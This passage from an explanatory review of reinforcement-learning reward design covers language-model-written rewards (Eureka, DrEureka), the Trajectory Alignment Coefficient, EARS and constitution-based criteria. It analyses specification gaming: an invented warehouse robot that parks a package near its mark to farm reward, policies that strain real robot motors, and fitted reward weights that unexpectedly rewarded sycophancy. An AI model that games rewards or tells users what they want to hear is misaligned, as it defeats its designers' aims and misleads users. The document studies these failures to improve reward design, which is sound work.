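If a fixed list helps so much, the model might as well have it from the start. Wang and colleagues therefore gave three models the list and full documentation before the first draft, then compared that draft with the reward after revision:

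| Model | DoorKey, first draft → revised | KeyCorridor, first draft → revised |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79% → 95% | 52% → 47% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 91% → 99.9% | 84% → 99.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99.5% → 99.6% | 63% → 78% |

None of the six changes was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Haiku's first drafts scored about 21 points higher on both tasks than they did with the short prompt, without extra training. Strong models still occasionally write a bad reward, and revision is most useful in those cases. On DoorKey, the average and spread of results from Opus 5's first drafts are consistent with nine policies that always succeeded and one that succeeded 11% of the time.

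Comparing a few rewards may work as well as diagnosing one. Wang and colleagues had Haiku write two rewards, revise the better one twice using only the training figures, and keep the best of the four. With the same number of episodes and requests to the model, this method reached 98% on DoorKey and 62% on KeyCorridor, compared with 95% and 47% for diagnosis. Again, neither difference was clear.

The warnings can also do harm. The running and hopping tasks have no definition of success, so the program recorded a success rate of zero while the average reward was around 2,000. It therefore warned of gaming in every round, and Haiku kept removing terms that worked. Wang and colleagues replaced the rule with one that checks whether the return is falling or has stalled. This stopped the false alarms but didn't clearly improve the results.

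Even in the grid worlds, the gaming rule can misclassify progress as cheating. Suppose a reward gives 0.5 for finding the key and 0.5 for opening the door. An agent that always finds the key and opens the door half the time averages 0.75, even if it never reaches the goal. The rule would flag this as gaming, although the agent is partway to solving the task. Looking at each term separately would distinguish this progress from gaming.

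### Limits that nobody stated

Training curves can look perfect even when a robot strains its motors while completing its task. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024) point out in *DrEureka* that a simulated robot can often score higher by over-exerting its motors or moving unnaturally, so a search that selects on the score tends to choose rewards without safety terms. They added a safety instruction to Eureka's prompt, asking for terms that encourage stability, smoothness and other qualities the task needs. They preferred this to adding a penalty afterwards, because too large a penalty can make the robot too cautious to do anything.

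In a test on a real four-legged robot, the Unitree Go1, GPT-4 wrote the reward for walking along a five-metre track. It also chose how much to vary friction, gravity, motor strength and other physical properties during training, a technique called domain randomisation, so that the policy would cope with differences between the simulator and the real world. Before GPT-4 chose the ranges, a program changed one property at a time and recorded the values at which an early policy still worked.

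| Reward | Randomisation in training | Speed on the real robot (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka, no safety instruction | None | 0.0 |
| DrEureka | None | 1.21 |
| DrEureka | GPT-4's ranges, within tested limits (average of 16) | 1.66 |
| DrEureka | GPT-4's ranges, without tested limits | 0.09 |
| Written by people | Chosen by people | 1.32 |

The fairest test of the safety instruction is to compare the Eureka and DrEureka rewards without randomisation, as *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) also does. Eureka's policy didn't walk at all, and DrEureka's walked at 1.21 metres per second. The instruction probably helped a lot, although luck also affects how good a reward each search produces.

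The same DrEureka reward also led to dangerous behaviour when the randomisation was wrong. Without tested limits on the randomisation ranges, 15 of the 16 policies moved jerkily, and many immediately set off the robot's automatic power cut-off. Nobody can therefore judge a reward safe from its code alone, because the behaviour also depends on the physics the policy trained in. Changing the friction or motor strength in the simulator is an easy way to expose a fragile policy before it controls a real robot. Ma and colleagues still ran all 16 policies on the robot, because each had trained under different physics, which made their simulated scores hard to compare.

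DrEureka also worked on a task for which no human-written reward existed, balancing and walking on a yoga ball. The robot stayed on for an average of 15 seconds in the laboratory, with a strap to catch it. In later work, Yang and colleagues were more cautious with hardware and used recordings for their robot test, partly to avoid the risk of letting a new policy control the machine.

A general request for smoothness doesn't specify how much force a particular object can withstand, and more success can come with rougher handling. In a project for a university course, students used GPT-4o and a Eureka-style search to write a reward for a simulated arm that picks up an object, which they treated as fragile. When they changed the training to keep the policy close to one that had learned from a sparse reward, success rose from 52% to 93%, but the share of abrupt movements rose from 24% to 58%.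 When they instead added penalties for forceful and abrupt commands, abrupt movements almost disappeared, but success fell to 3%. Forceful commands became more common, perhaps because an arm that pushes hard all the time never has to change its command abruptly. Safety penalties need testing on each task, because in a second task, sliding an object to a target, the same penalties made movements much gentler with almost no loss of success.

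### Diagnosing a reward from four checkpoints

Suppose a language model writes the following reward for the warehouse robot. The robot earns 10 points per metre of progress towards the mark, and 0.1 for every step on which the package is within 20 centimetres of it. It loses 0.05 for every step and 1 for every contact harder than 100 newtons. The package starts one metre away, and a run ends when it reaches the mark or after 200 steps. The table shows invented averages per run at four points in training:

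| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress | 1.0 | 7.0 | 9.2 | 9.0 |
| Near the mark | 0.0 | 0.8 | 10.0 | 16.0 |
| Cost of steps | −10.0 | −8.0 | −9.0 | −10.0 |
| Hard contacts | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| **Total reward** | −9.0 | −0.2 | 10.2 | 15.0 |
| **Task score** (runs that reach the mark) | 0% | 40% | 20% | 0% |
| Peak force in newtons (not in the reward) | 15 | 50 | 80 | 95 |

Wang and colleagues' rule would flag the reward as too weak at the first checkpoint. That would be premature, because the robot succeeds 40% of the time by the second checkpoint.

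After that, the total reward rises by 15.2 points while success falls to zero, a pattern typical of specification gaming. The reward for being near the mark also rises by 15.2 points, so it is the term to examine. The other rows show that at the fourth checkpoint every run lasts the full 200 steps (a step penalty of 10) and the package ends up 10 centimetres short (9 points for progress). The robot parks the package near the mark and waits, because each step there earns 0.1 and loses only 0.05. Parking earns 15 points, whereas pushing the package onto the mark and finishing on step 60, after 20 steps in the zone, would earn 10 + 2 − 3 = 9.

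With a bonus of 10 for success, finishing would score 19 points, more than the 15 for parking. But if someone later allowed runs of 400 steps, parking would score 25 and the problem would return. A safer repair is to cut the reward for being near the mark to 0.04, so that every step of waiting lowers the total score. In a 200-step run, parking then scores 5.4 and finishing scores 7.8. Until a new policy is ready, the second checkpoint's policy is the one to keep. Choosing by training reward helped in the equal-terms comparison of search methods, but here it would pick the fourth checkpoint, which never succeeds.

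The penalty for hard contacts stays at zero throughout. That could mean that the robot is gentle or that the limit is too high, and the reward terms and task score can't show which. The peak force has climbed to just below 100 newtons, where the penalty starts, but Eureka's reward reflection would leave it out because it isn't a reward term. Only somebody who knows what is in the package can supply the right limit. If the package can only take 60 newtons, the robot is already too rough by the third checkpoint.

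## Checking a written reward against the one that was meant

Some faults, such as a missing limit on force, show up in neither the reward nor the task score. To catch them, someone has to compare the reward function with what the person had in mind, which is usually not written down. One substitute is to ask a person to rank some trajectories and check whether the reward function ranks them the same way. Another is to hide a known reward function from a language model and see how closely the model can reproduce it from a description.

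### The case for relying on language

*The End of Reward Engineering* (Su, Sun and Yu, 2026) argues that people will soon state their objectives in ordinary language instead of designing rewards by hand. The paper is mainly about groups of robots that work together, but its argument is general.

Language expresses concepts directly. "Collaborate efficiently" covers dividing up the work, handing things over smoothly and recovering from failures, and a weighted sum of task completion and collisions leaves out most of that. The same words apply to two robots or twenty, in a warehouse or a hospital, while hand-tuned weights may not. Language models also learn from text that people wrote, so they already encode human preferences and what such a phrase normally implies. Su and colleagues call this "human alignment by default".

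Su and colleagues' main evidence is Eureka, which they say wrote its rewards from environment code and language descriptions alone. But Eureka also used the task score to choose among candidates, so its results don't show how much the descriptions conveyed. Su and colleagues also propose five experiments of their own but don't report results for any of them.

They also acknowledge that language is ambiguous. "Agents should cooperate" could mean sharing resources, staying out of each other's way or actively helping, and the same model may write quite different rewards for it under different prompts. Even if a model interpreted "efficiently" exactly as intended, it would still have to set the penalty for a collision relative to the penalty for each extra second.

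### Comparing two rankings

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, offer a way to measure how well a reward function matches a person's wishes without training a policy. The person compares some trajectories, a program ranks the same trajectories by their returns, and the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC) measures how far the two orderings agree:

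$$\text{TAC} = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P + Q + X_0)(P + Q + Y_0)}}$$

*P* is the number of pairs that the reward function and the person put in the same order, and *Q* is the number they put in opposite orders. *X₀* is the number of pairs that only the reward function rates as equal, and *Y₀* is the number that only the person rates as equal. The result is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete reversal.

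Muslimani and colleagues give an example about a self-driving car. A safe trip earns 10, staying parked earns 0 and a crash earns −50. The fourth option is a gamble that ends in a safe trip 90% of the time and a crash 10% of the time. Its expected return is 9 − 5 = 4, so the reward function ranks it above staying parked. A person would probably rather stay parked than gamble, but would agree with the rest of the order. Four options make six pairs, of which five are in the same order in both rankings and one is reversed. There are no ties, so the TAC is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

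If there are no ties, the share of pairs in the right order is (1 + TAC)/2. A TAC of 0.67 means 83% of pairs are in the right order, and a TAC of 0 means 50% are, the same as chance.

Multiplying a reward by a positive number doesn't change its TAC. Neither does potential-based shaping, as long as the trajectories in each pair start from the same state or the same mix of states. A designer would want this, since neither change affects which policy is best.

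In a first test, 11 practitioners chose the better of two reward functions for Booth and colleagues' grid with food and water. They chose correctly 65% of the time when they saw only the functions, and 93% when they also saw each one's TAC. The ranking used to compute the TAC came from the task score, which stood in for an expert.

*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports a harder test, in which another 11 practitioners set eight reward weights from scratch for Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft that has to touch down on a pad between two flags. One of the researchers had already picked the better landing in each pair of video clips. All the participants saw the returns their weights gave to a sample of these clips, and six also saw the TAC. Policies trained with those six people's rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time on average,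 compared with 20% for the other five.

The difference was statistically significant, but it comes from very few people. With five participants, an average of 20% and a standard error of 20 points are only possible if one person's reward worked nearly every time and the other four people's rewards almost never did. Tuning was also laborious, since participants changed their weights 44 times on average with the TAC and 50 times without it.

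The researchers therefore also had a program find the weights. The ordinary TAC jumps whenever a pair changes order, which makes it hard to optimise, so they replaced it with a smooth version called Soft-TAC:

$$\text{Soft-TAC} = \text{average of } y\,\tanh\big(\alpha\,(G_1 - G_2)\big)$$

Here *G₁* and *G₂* are the returns of the two trajectories, *y* is 1 if the person preferred the first and −1 if they preferred the second, and α sets how sharply the function responds. Because tanh stays between −1 and 1, one wrong label can do only limited damage. With the usual Bradley-Terry fit, the penalty for disagreeing with a label keeps growing as the returns move apart. Soft-TAC matched or beat the usual fit on three simulated tasks, and in the racing game Gran Turismo 7 it produced more clearly distinct driving styles.

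The TAC can save training time too. The system in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* has a language model write many rewards, calculates how well each agrees with the preferences collected so far, and trains agents only with the best few. But those preferences come from a vision-language model, so the filter selects the rewards that best match another model's judgement.

### What a high coefficient can hide

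Suppose the designer of the self-driving car doubles the crash penalty to 100. The gamble now has an expected return of 9 − 10 = −1, the order matches the person's, and the TAC is 1. A penalty of 10,000 also gives a TAC of 1. But with a penalty of 100, setting out has a positive expected return whenever the chance of a crash is below 9%, and with a penalty of 10,000, only when it is below 0.1%. A ranking of four options isn't enough to tell which of these thresholds is closer to what the person wants. Adding gambles with a 5% and a 1% chance of a crash would help distinguish them.

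The TAC also weights all pairs equally, while training favors whatever behavior earns the most reward. A reward function could rank 99 of 100 trajectories perfectly but put the worst one, a crash, at the top. A policy trained with this reward would learn to crash, yet the TAC would be 0.96 because only 99 of the 4,950 pairs are in the wrong order.

For the same reason, the choice of trajectories matters. Muslimani and colleagues advise choosing ones with clearly different behaviour, for example from agents partly trained with different rewards. In the food-and-water grid, a TAC calculated from 12 trajectories was highly correlated with one calculated from 1,200. But a sample can't include an exploit that no agent has found yet. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) describes a related problem, in which a learned reward looks sound because the agent that learned alongside it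 behaves well, but fails when a new agent trains on it from the beginning. A low TAC is therefore a good reason to reject a reward before training, but a reward with a high TAC still has to be tested by training an agent on it.

### Hiding a reward and describing it

With a measure of this kind, researchers can test how much of a reward function a description conveys. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, did so on three simulated tasks where trial and error would be dangerous or expensive in real life. For each task they took two reference rewards from earlier research:

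| Task | First reference | Second reference |
|---|---|---|
| Setting pandemic rules | Penalises critical cases, strict rules, changes of rules, and tightening the rules when infections are low | The same without the last penalty |
| Dosing insulin | Penalises unhealthy blood sugar, insulin use and death | Penalises the cost of insulin, low blood sugar and death |
| Driving vehicles on a highway | Rewards traffic close to a target speed, penalises small gaps and harsh acceleration, gives 0 for a collision | Average speed of all vehicles |

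Gemini 3 then wrote a reward function for each task without seeing the reference. One version of the prompt contained only the task and the list of variables that the simulator records. The other two also included a description of the reward.

The "realistic" description is meant to be something a careful person could write. A language model wrote it from a summary of the reference by filling in a form with the goals, the outcomes to avoid and how to balance them. For the first pandemic reward, the description says to keep restrictions as low as possible, avoid "flip-flopping" and be very hesitant to tighten the rules when infections are low. It gives no numbers for any of these trade-offs.

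The "privileged" description is probably more detailed than a person could write. A model wrote it from the reference reward's code, including how much each outcome counts relative to the others. For example, a rise of one percentage point in the share of people who are critically ill counts as much as imposing the strictest rules.

To score each reward, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues collected 500 trajectories from different stages of training a policy with the reference. They calculated the TAC between the rankings of these trajectories under Gemini's reward and under the reference.

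Their central finding is that even a very detailed description often produced a reward no better than one written with no description. On the first insulin reference, the TAC was 0.16 with no description, 0.27 with the realistic description and 0.21 with the privileged one. The standard errors were between 0.17 and 0.29, too large to tell these scores apart. A TAC of 0.21 means that about 60% of the pairs were in the right order. On the first pandemic reference, the privileged description gave a TAC of no more than 0.14, and none of the three prompts scored above 0.37.

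The descriptions did help with simpler rewards. On the second traffic reference, which is just average speed, the TAC rose from 0.67 with no description to 0.94 with the realistic one and 1.00 with the privileged one. On the second insulin reference, it rose from 0.20 at best with no description to 0.79 and 0.84, respectively. Language can convey some rewards almost completely, but it failed where the reference had several terms with unusual shapes. Su and colleagues expect language to be most useful for objectives that are hard to write as a formula.

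Direct prompting got only one attempt in the test, with no chance to train a policy and revise the reward. That is the right comparison when trial and error is too dangerous, but Eureka would presumably do better on the same tasks in a simulator.

### Asking about imagined outcomes

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues propose an alternative called EARS, short for Experience-Free Autonomous Reward Specification. It also avoids running anything in the environment, but it asks which of two outcomes is better instead of asking for a finished formula:

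1. Two copies of Gemini 3, one playing a stakeholder and the other a facilitator, go through a fixed series of prompts. They list aims that people might have, drop the ones that the simulator's variables can't measure, and write each remaining aim as a short program. These programs are the reward terms.
2. The model estimates the lowest and highest total that each term could reach over a whole run.
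3. A program makes up outcomes by picking a random total for each term within its range. One might have few critical cases under a long lockdown, and another more cases under looser rules.
4. The program selects a pair of outcomes that the answers so far leave undecided. The two differ in at most two terms, so that the choice is easier to think about.
5. Somebody or something picks the better outcome, and the program repeats steps 3 to 5 with the new answer included.
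6. The program fits one weight to each term so that the reward agrees with the answers.

An imagined outcome is a list of totals with no underlying states or actions, and it may be physically impossible. A choice between imagined outcomes can still reveal a trade-off, just as someone can say how much they would pay for a house that nobody has built.

In the version that treats every answer as reliable, each answer sets a condition on the weights. If *T_A* and *T_B* are the lists of totals and the answer is *A*, the weights *w* must satisfy

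$$w \cdot (T_A - T_B) \ge \varepsilon$$

where ε is a very small positive number. The program looks for weights that satisfy all the conditions at once. To choose the next question, it works out the lowest and highest values that *w* · (*T_A* − *T_B*) could still take. If both have the same sign, every remaining set of weights gives the same answer and the question is pointless. Otherwise the program prefers the pair with the widest range.

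Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues first had a stand-in for each reference reward answer the questions. They needed stand-ins that could score imagined outcomes, because the references score real runs. With 2,000 answers, EARS scored 0.73 and 0.94 on the two pandemic references and 0.74 and 0.71 on the two insulin references. These scores are probably too high, because the researchers fitted the stand-ins to the same 500 trajectories that they later used for the test. The same caution applies to their finding that EARS needed no more answers than methods that learn from real trajectories.

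The second experiment doesn't have this problem. Gemini answered the questions itself after reading one of the two descriptions, with a majority vote over three attempts at each question. The table compares the results with direct prompting from the same description:

| Reference reward | Realistic: direct | Realistic: EARS | Privileged: direct | Privileged: EARS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic, second | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
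| Insulin, first | 0.27 | 0.85 | 0.21 | 0.84 |
| Insulin, second | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Traffic, first | 0.27 | about 0 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Traffic, second | 0.94 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

On the first pandemic reference, EARS scored 0.32 with the privileged description, compared with 0.14 at best for direct prompting. With the realistic description, neither method scored above 0.43.

EARS usually did better, but most of the differences are small, and each cell averages only three repetitions. The striking result is on the first insulin reference, where EARS ordered about 92% of the pairs correctly from the realistic description, which contains no numerical trade-offs. Using the privileged description instead did not improve that result.

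The clear exception is the first traffic reference with the realistic description, where direct prompting scored 0.27 and EARS about 0. This may be partly because a run with a collision "counts for nothing" under the description, while the reference gives 0 only for the step on which the collision happens, so the car keeps the reward it earned before. A model that followed the description would rank such runs lower than the reference does.

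### Weights or terms?

Ma and colleagues suggested that human designers are better at knowing which variables matter than at combining them. The same question arises for language models in EARS, because a low TAC could come from badly chosen terms or badly chosen weights.

Direct prompting failed on the insulin task even though the privileged description states the correct weights in words. Difficulty choosing the weights may therefore not explain the failure, although the same model with the same description did far better when it compared outcomes instead of writing weights into code.

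The formula for the first insulin reference shows how this can happen. Leaving out death and a common factor of 10, the cost of each step is a blood-sugar risk plus the insulin dose *u*:

$$\text{cost} = \big[3.5506\,\big((\ln b)^{0.8353} - 3.7932\big)\big]^2 + u$$

Here *b* is blood sugar in milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). The privileged description correctly says that one unit of risk counts as much as one unit of insulin, but it calls the risk only a "non-linear transformation" of blood sugar. It doesn't say that the formula penalizes low blood sugar more than high. The risk is zero at about 139 mg/dL, 2.5 at 70 and about 0.8 at 208. Both of those values are 69 away from 139, but the risk is about three times as high at the lower one. If a model writes a reward that uses the distance from 139 as the risk, the risk is 69 in both cases. That reward is badly wrong even with the correct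 one-to-one weight, because the effect of a weight depends on the scale of the term it multiplies.

The first pandemic reference has a similar gap. Its formula subtracts 10 for raising the rules by one level when nobody is infected, as much as it subtracts for 100 steps of the strictest lockdown. The penalty shrinks as infections rise and vanishes when 0.5% of the population is infected, critically ill or dead. The description gives the condition for the penalty only as "negligible or very low" infections. If a model took this to mean 5%, its reward function would penalise a government for acting during a serious outbreak. The second pandemic reference is identical except that it lacks this penalty, and direct prompting did much better on it.

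These two cases suggest that the shapes and thresholds of the terms cause much of the trouble. Comparing outcomes avoids part of it, because the weights are fitted to the scale of the model's own terms, but it can't add a threshold that none of the terms contains.

EARS also depends on having sensible terms. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues skipped the conversation between the two models and used the simulator's raw variables as terms, the TAC fell from 0.74 to 0.44 on the first insulin reference and from 0.71 to 0.07 on the second. They attribute the drop to the many irrelevant variables, which use up questions without revealing anything about the goal.

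On the other hand, the weights also seem to be a problem for the first pandemic reference. EARS scored 0.73 when the stand-in for the reference answered the questions, and 0.32 when Gemini answered them from the privileged description. The terms were apparently good enough to express most of the order, but Gemini's choices led to the wrong weights. The comparison is imperfect because the stand-in is flattering and the model wrote new terms each time.

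An experiment that kept EARS's terms fixed and had Gemini write the weights directly would separate the two causes. The existing results show that fitting weights to comparisons helps on some tasks, but they don't show how much of the original failure was due to the weights.

The reference rewards are formulas that researchers wrote as benchmarks. Language models wrote the descriptions, and formulas or Gemini gave the answers, so the study doesn't show whether EARS can recover what a patient or a health minister wants. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say it is an open question whether people can reason sensibly about outcomes that may be impossible. They didn't train policies with the finished rewards, because of the cost. The 500 test trajectories all come from policies being trained on the reference reward, so they probably contain few runs that exploit a mistake in EARS's version.

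### Starting from objectives

*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) describes a more formal way to design the same kind of reward, a weighted sum of measurable outcomes. Knox is also one of the EARS researchers. The process is for people without training in reinforcement learning, and most of its steps don't need a language model.

The first step is to ask why each aim matters, until the answers stop leading to deeper aims. Someone planning a car journey might want to avoid traffic and roadworks to save time, and to avoid tolls and choose fuel-efficient routes to save money. The person then chooses a measure for each deeper aim, such as the length of the trip in seconds and its cost in dollars. This should filter out aims that are only hints about how to do the task.

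The second step shortens the list. The person draws a graph of which outcomes cause which others and gives each outcome a number for how hard it is to measure. A program then finds the set with the lowest total that covers everything the person cares about. An outcome is covered if it is in the set, or if all its direct causes are covered. Suppose damage to a package depends on the speed at contact and on how hard the robot squeezes. The reward can leave out damage if it includes both causes. If the person forgets to draw squeezing as a cause, the program may include only speed, and the robot can touch the package slowly and then crush it. This use of causes is still safer than Yang and colleagues' graph, where a penalty stays in the reward only if it affects the task score, because here damage counts if the person listed it.

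The third step finds the weights by asking "would you rather" questions about invented outcomes, as EARS does, but Shi and Knox choose each question to cut the remaining possibilities roughly in half, which can be much more efficient. In the warehouse robot example, each step has a penalty of 0.05, and the penalty for a knock could be anywhere from 0.7 to 5. A person could be asked whether avoiding three knocks is worth 45 extra steps, or whether it is worth 171. The EARS rule for reliable answers rates both questions equally, because the possible difference in return has a range of 12.9 in each case. But the answer to the first only shows whether the knock penalty is above 0.75, which is very likely anyway, while the answer to the second shows whether it is above 2.85, the middle of the range. Six questions that each halve the range would narrow it to less than 0.1. The number of questions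 needed grows only a little faster than the number of terms in the reward.

Shi and Knox also point out that the answers can never contradict each other, because the method never asks a question that earlier answers have settled. This means that a person's mistakes can go undetected. Suppose the manager's true penalty is 4, but she misreads the question about 171 steps and says that avoiding the knocks isn't worth it. The method then rules out every penalty above 2.85. Her later answers, however careful, push the estimate up towards 2.85, and no contradiction reveals the mistake. The most efficient questions also become the hardest to answer, since they approach the point where the person answering has no preference. Repeating a few earlier questions would make the method somewhat less efficient but would expose mistakes like this one.

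### Weights over described behaviours

The same approach works for training language models. Anthropic has published a constitution, a long document describing how its Claude models should behave. *From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026) uses Claude Opus 4.7 to turn this document into 329 criteria, such as overstating certainty or giving excessively harsh feedback. A language model scores each answer on the criteria, and the reward is a weighted sum of the scores.

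Each criterion is written so that a higher score always means more of one behaviour. For instance, harsh feedback and soft feedback are separate criteria. If they were the two ends of a single scale, the best answers would be in the middle, but a weighted sum can reward only one end or the other. Blood sugar needs its own curve because its best values are also in the middle.

The judge can't score some criteria from the answer alone. To score sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, it compares the answer with answers to a version of the question that leaves out the user's opinion, and checks whether the substance has changed.

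The constitution doesn't specify how much each criterion should count. Gaebler and colleagues estimated the weights for the 89 criteria that mattered in their experiments, using three smaller models, including Gemma 3 12B. Each model read the constitution's guidance and ranked a set of answers, and a program found the weights that best predicted the ranking. Gaebler and colleagues then changed some weights by hand, picked the answer with the highest reward for each question, and trained the model on those answers.

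Changing one weight mostly had the intended effect. Rewarding conservative arguments more and liberal ones less made all three models' answers more conservative, including on political topics that were not in the training data, and had little effect on harmfulness. A higher weight on fulfilling requests made the models more helpful but also more harmful, so someone still had to choose the balance.

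The fitted weights also unexpectedly rewarded sycophancy, which the developers didn't want, even though the models had ranked the answers with guidance from a constitution. This is direct evidence against the idea that a model's judgement is aligned by default. Because the reward was a readable list of named behaviours, Gaebler and colleagues could find the incentive and turn it into a penalty, which made the trained models much less sensitive to users' opinions.

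A fixed list of criteria can also keep out biases that nobody listed. When Gaebler and colleagues used preference labels with a deliberate gender bias, conventional reward models learned most of the bias, while the weighted criteria passed on much less of it. But a good quality that is missing from the criteria can't earn any reward either, however often people prefer answers that have it. The training also only selected among answers that had already been written. A reinforcement-learning agent searches much harder for ways to score highly, and would be more likely to find answers that satisfy the judge without showing the behaviour that the criterion describes.

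## Estimating one person's reward weights from what a model knows about people

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues gave a model a description of the reward it had to recover, and Shi and Knox's method asks the person questions. Sometimes a robot needs weights before anyone can do either. For example, a warehouse might have a new manager, and all anyone knows is that she is 34, used to run a parcel depot and now ships glassware. A language model's training text includes a lot about how people trade speed against care, so the model can suggest a knock penalty for her immediately. It is harder to find out whether that penalty reflects her own preferences or only those of managers in general.

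### Three standards for an estimate

An estimated reward weight is *plausible* if it falls within the range observed in people. It is *accurate for the group* if it is close to the average for people who fit the same description. It is *accurate for the person* if it is closer to that person's own weight than the group average is. Estimating personal trade-offs requires accuracy for the person, because anyone who knows the group average can use it for everyone in the group without a language model.

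Natural-looking behaviour is weak evidence that a reward's weights are right, because very different weights can produce it. In *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction*, Selder, Kristensson and colleagues (2025) trained over 500 policies to control a simulated human arm in tasks such as pointing and pressing buttons. Their reward had a bonus for success and penalties for distance from the target and for effort, each with its own weight. The arm often moved successfully with an effort weight of zero, so they advise leaving that term out unless the movement trembles. Yet researchers broadly agree that people try to save effort. An arm that moves like a person's therefore reveals little about how much any particular person minds effort.

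Three controls help to tell the standards apart. One is to check whether the individual estimates predict people's choices better than the group's average weights do. Another is to have the model estimate one manager's weights from another manager's details. If the estimates are just as accurate, the details weren't helping. The last is to test on held-out choices, which neither the model nor anyone fitting the weights has seen.

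*Learning Side-by-Side Navigation for Personal Mobility Vehicles from Human Drivers* (2026) used the last of these controls but no language model. The study fitted one set of reward weights to recordings of people driving small vehicles in pairs. It then refitted the weights ten times, each time leaving out one pair of drivers and testing on that pair's choices. On the full data, the fitted weights had a log-likelihood of −3.346, compared with −3.786 for equal weights and −4.774 for chance. If these are averages per choice, the typical probability given to the driver's actual choice was 3.5% with the fitted weights, 2.3% with equal weights and 0.8% by chance.

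Leaving out whole pairs tests whether shared weights carry over to new people, so it measures accuracy for the group. To measure accuracy for an individual, the researchers would have to hold out some of each driver's choices and check whether that driver's own weights predict those choices better than the shared weights do.

### Perfect order, nearly identical robots

An invented example shows why these controls matter. Four managers each divide a total weight of 1 between saving time and avoiding knocks. If the weight on time is *w*, the robot should accept up to *w*/(1 − *w*) knocks to save a minute. A language model estimates *w* for each manager from a short description:

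| Manager | True weight on time | Knocks accepted per minute saved | Model's estimate | Knocks the robot accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.82 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.92 |
| C | 0.6 | 1.50 | 0.52 | 1.08 |
| D | 0.8 | 4.00 | 0.55 | 1.22 |

The model puts the managers in the right order, and every estimate is plausible. The estimates average 0.5, as do the true weights. Swapping the descriptions of A and D raises the mean error from 0.165 to 0.215, so the model is using the details.

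Yet giving all four managers the average weight of 0.5 has a mean error of 0.20, only slightly worse than the estimates' 0.165. The four robots would also behave almost alike. If a shortcut saves one minute and causes two knocks, none of them would take it, although D wants the robot to. If it saves two minutes and causes one knock, all four would take it, although A doesn't want that. The estimates lead to a different decision from the average only when a shortcut causes between 0.82 and 1.22 knocks per minute saved.

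The estimates in this case are easy to correct by measuring how widely real managers differ and stretching them to match. Multiplying each estimate's distance from 0.5 by six gives 0.20, 0.38, 0.62 and 0.80, which are very close to the true values.

Stretching works here only because the order is right. Suppose the estimates and the true weights have a correlation of *r*. Even the best straight-line rescaling leaves a typical (root-mean-square) error of

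$$\sqrt{1 - r^2} \times \text{the error from giving everyone the average}$$

With a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 0.98, so the individual estimates are at most 2% better than using the average. Stretching them to the full human range would make them much worse, because it would mostly magnify errors. Estimates close to the average may therefore be reasonable when a description says little about the person.

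### The value of an hour

A similar compression appears when language models trade time against money. Transport researchers summarise that trade-off as the value of travel time, the amount someone would pay to save an hour. It is the ratio of the reward weight on time to the reward weight on cost.

Yan, Liu and Yin (2025), in *Valuing Time in Silicon*, measured this ratio for GPT-4o. They told the model to imagine being a driver with a given wage, sex, age, education and reason for travelling, then had it rank 13 options that differed in price, duration and whether there were trucks on the road. They collected 60 rankings for each combination and fitted the weights that best explained the rankings.

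| Wage per hour | GPT-4o's value of an hour, as a share of the wage | The same value in dollars |
|---|---|---|
| $15 | 45% | $6.74 |
| $25 | 31% | $7.80 |
| $35 | 24% | $8.38 |
| $50 | 18% | $8.77 |

In the survey of real drivers that supplied the options, the value of an hour was between $6.02 and $10.56 after adjusting for inflation, so all four of GPT-4o's values are plausible. They are also in the right order, since people with higher wages generally pay more to save time. But the wage more than triples across the table, while the value of an hour rises by only 30%. Yan and colleagues found that GPT-4o's values responded to income much less than human travellers' values did, for every set of prices and every travel purpose they tried. GPT-4o's values for low earners were also too high as a share of the wage. In the human survey, that share was between 14% and 26%.

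The prices on offer had a much larger effect than the description of the driver. Yan and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same journey times and higher prices. Their regressions imply that a woman in her twenties with a degree, earning $25 an hour and travelling on business, values an hour at about $8 with the cheapest set of options and about $43 with the most expensive. Being male changed the value by 7% at most. Yan and colleagues consider the effect of prices human-like, because people's answers also shift with the prices they see. It is still a problem for a reward designer, because the same imaginary person gets very different weights depending on the examples in the prompt.

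Yan and colleagues could compare GPT-4o only with groups, because their drivers were combinations of characteristics and not real people. A real woman who fits that description may value an hour at $2 or $60, and the experiment can't determine which.

### Describing people to a model in more detail

A longer description of a person might bring the estimate closer to that person's actual weights. Researchers have tested this mostly by having models predict people's choices and survey answers. That is indirect evidence about weights, because a model can predict a choice correctly using the wrong weights.

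In *GTA*, Lämmer, Colley and Ebel (2026) simulated traffic in Berlin with agents based on survey records of real households. For each agent, a language model turned characteristics such as household income into a written persona, planned the agent's day and chose its transport. The agents reproduced how the use of cars, public transport and other modes varies with socioeconomic status, but they had systematic biases in how far they travelled and which mode they preferred. The language model also made up personality details for each persona, which may make an agent's behaviour more varied but can't make it more like that of the household in the record.

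*LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Representative Agents for Traffic Modeling* (Sun and Li, 2025) uses a single model agent to represent a group of similar travellers. As expected, the high-income agents were willing to pay more for convenience. Giving the agents fuller background information made the results vary less from run to run, though consistent results can still be wrong about a particular person.

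The best evidence about individuals comes from Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. A digital twin here is a language model that answers questions as a particular real person. Each person had answered more than 500 questions about their background, personality, reasoning and economic preferences, and the model saw all the answers. The same people then took part in 19 new studies with 164 measured outcomes, such as their willingness to share an article or apply for a job. Peng and colleagues compared each person's answers with the twin's and repeated the test with less information in the prompt:

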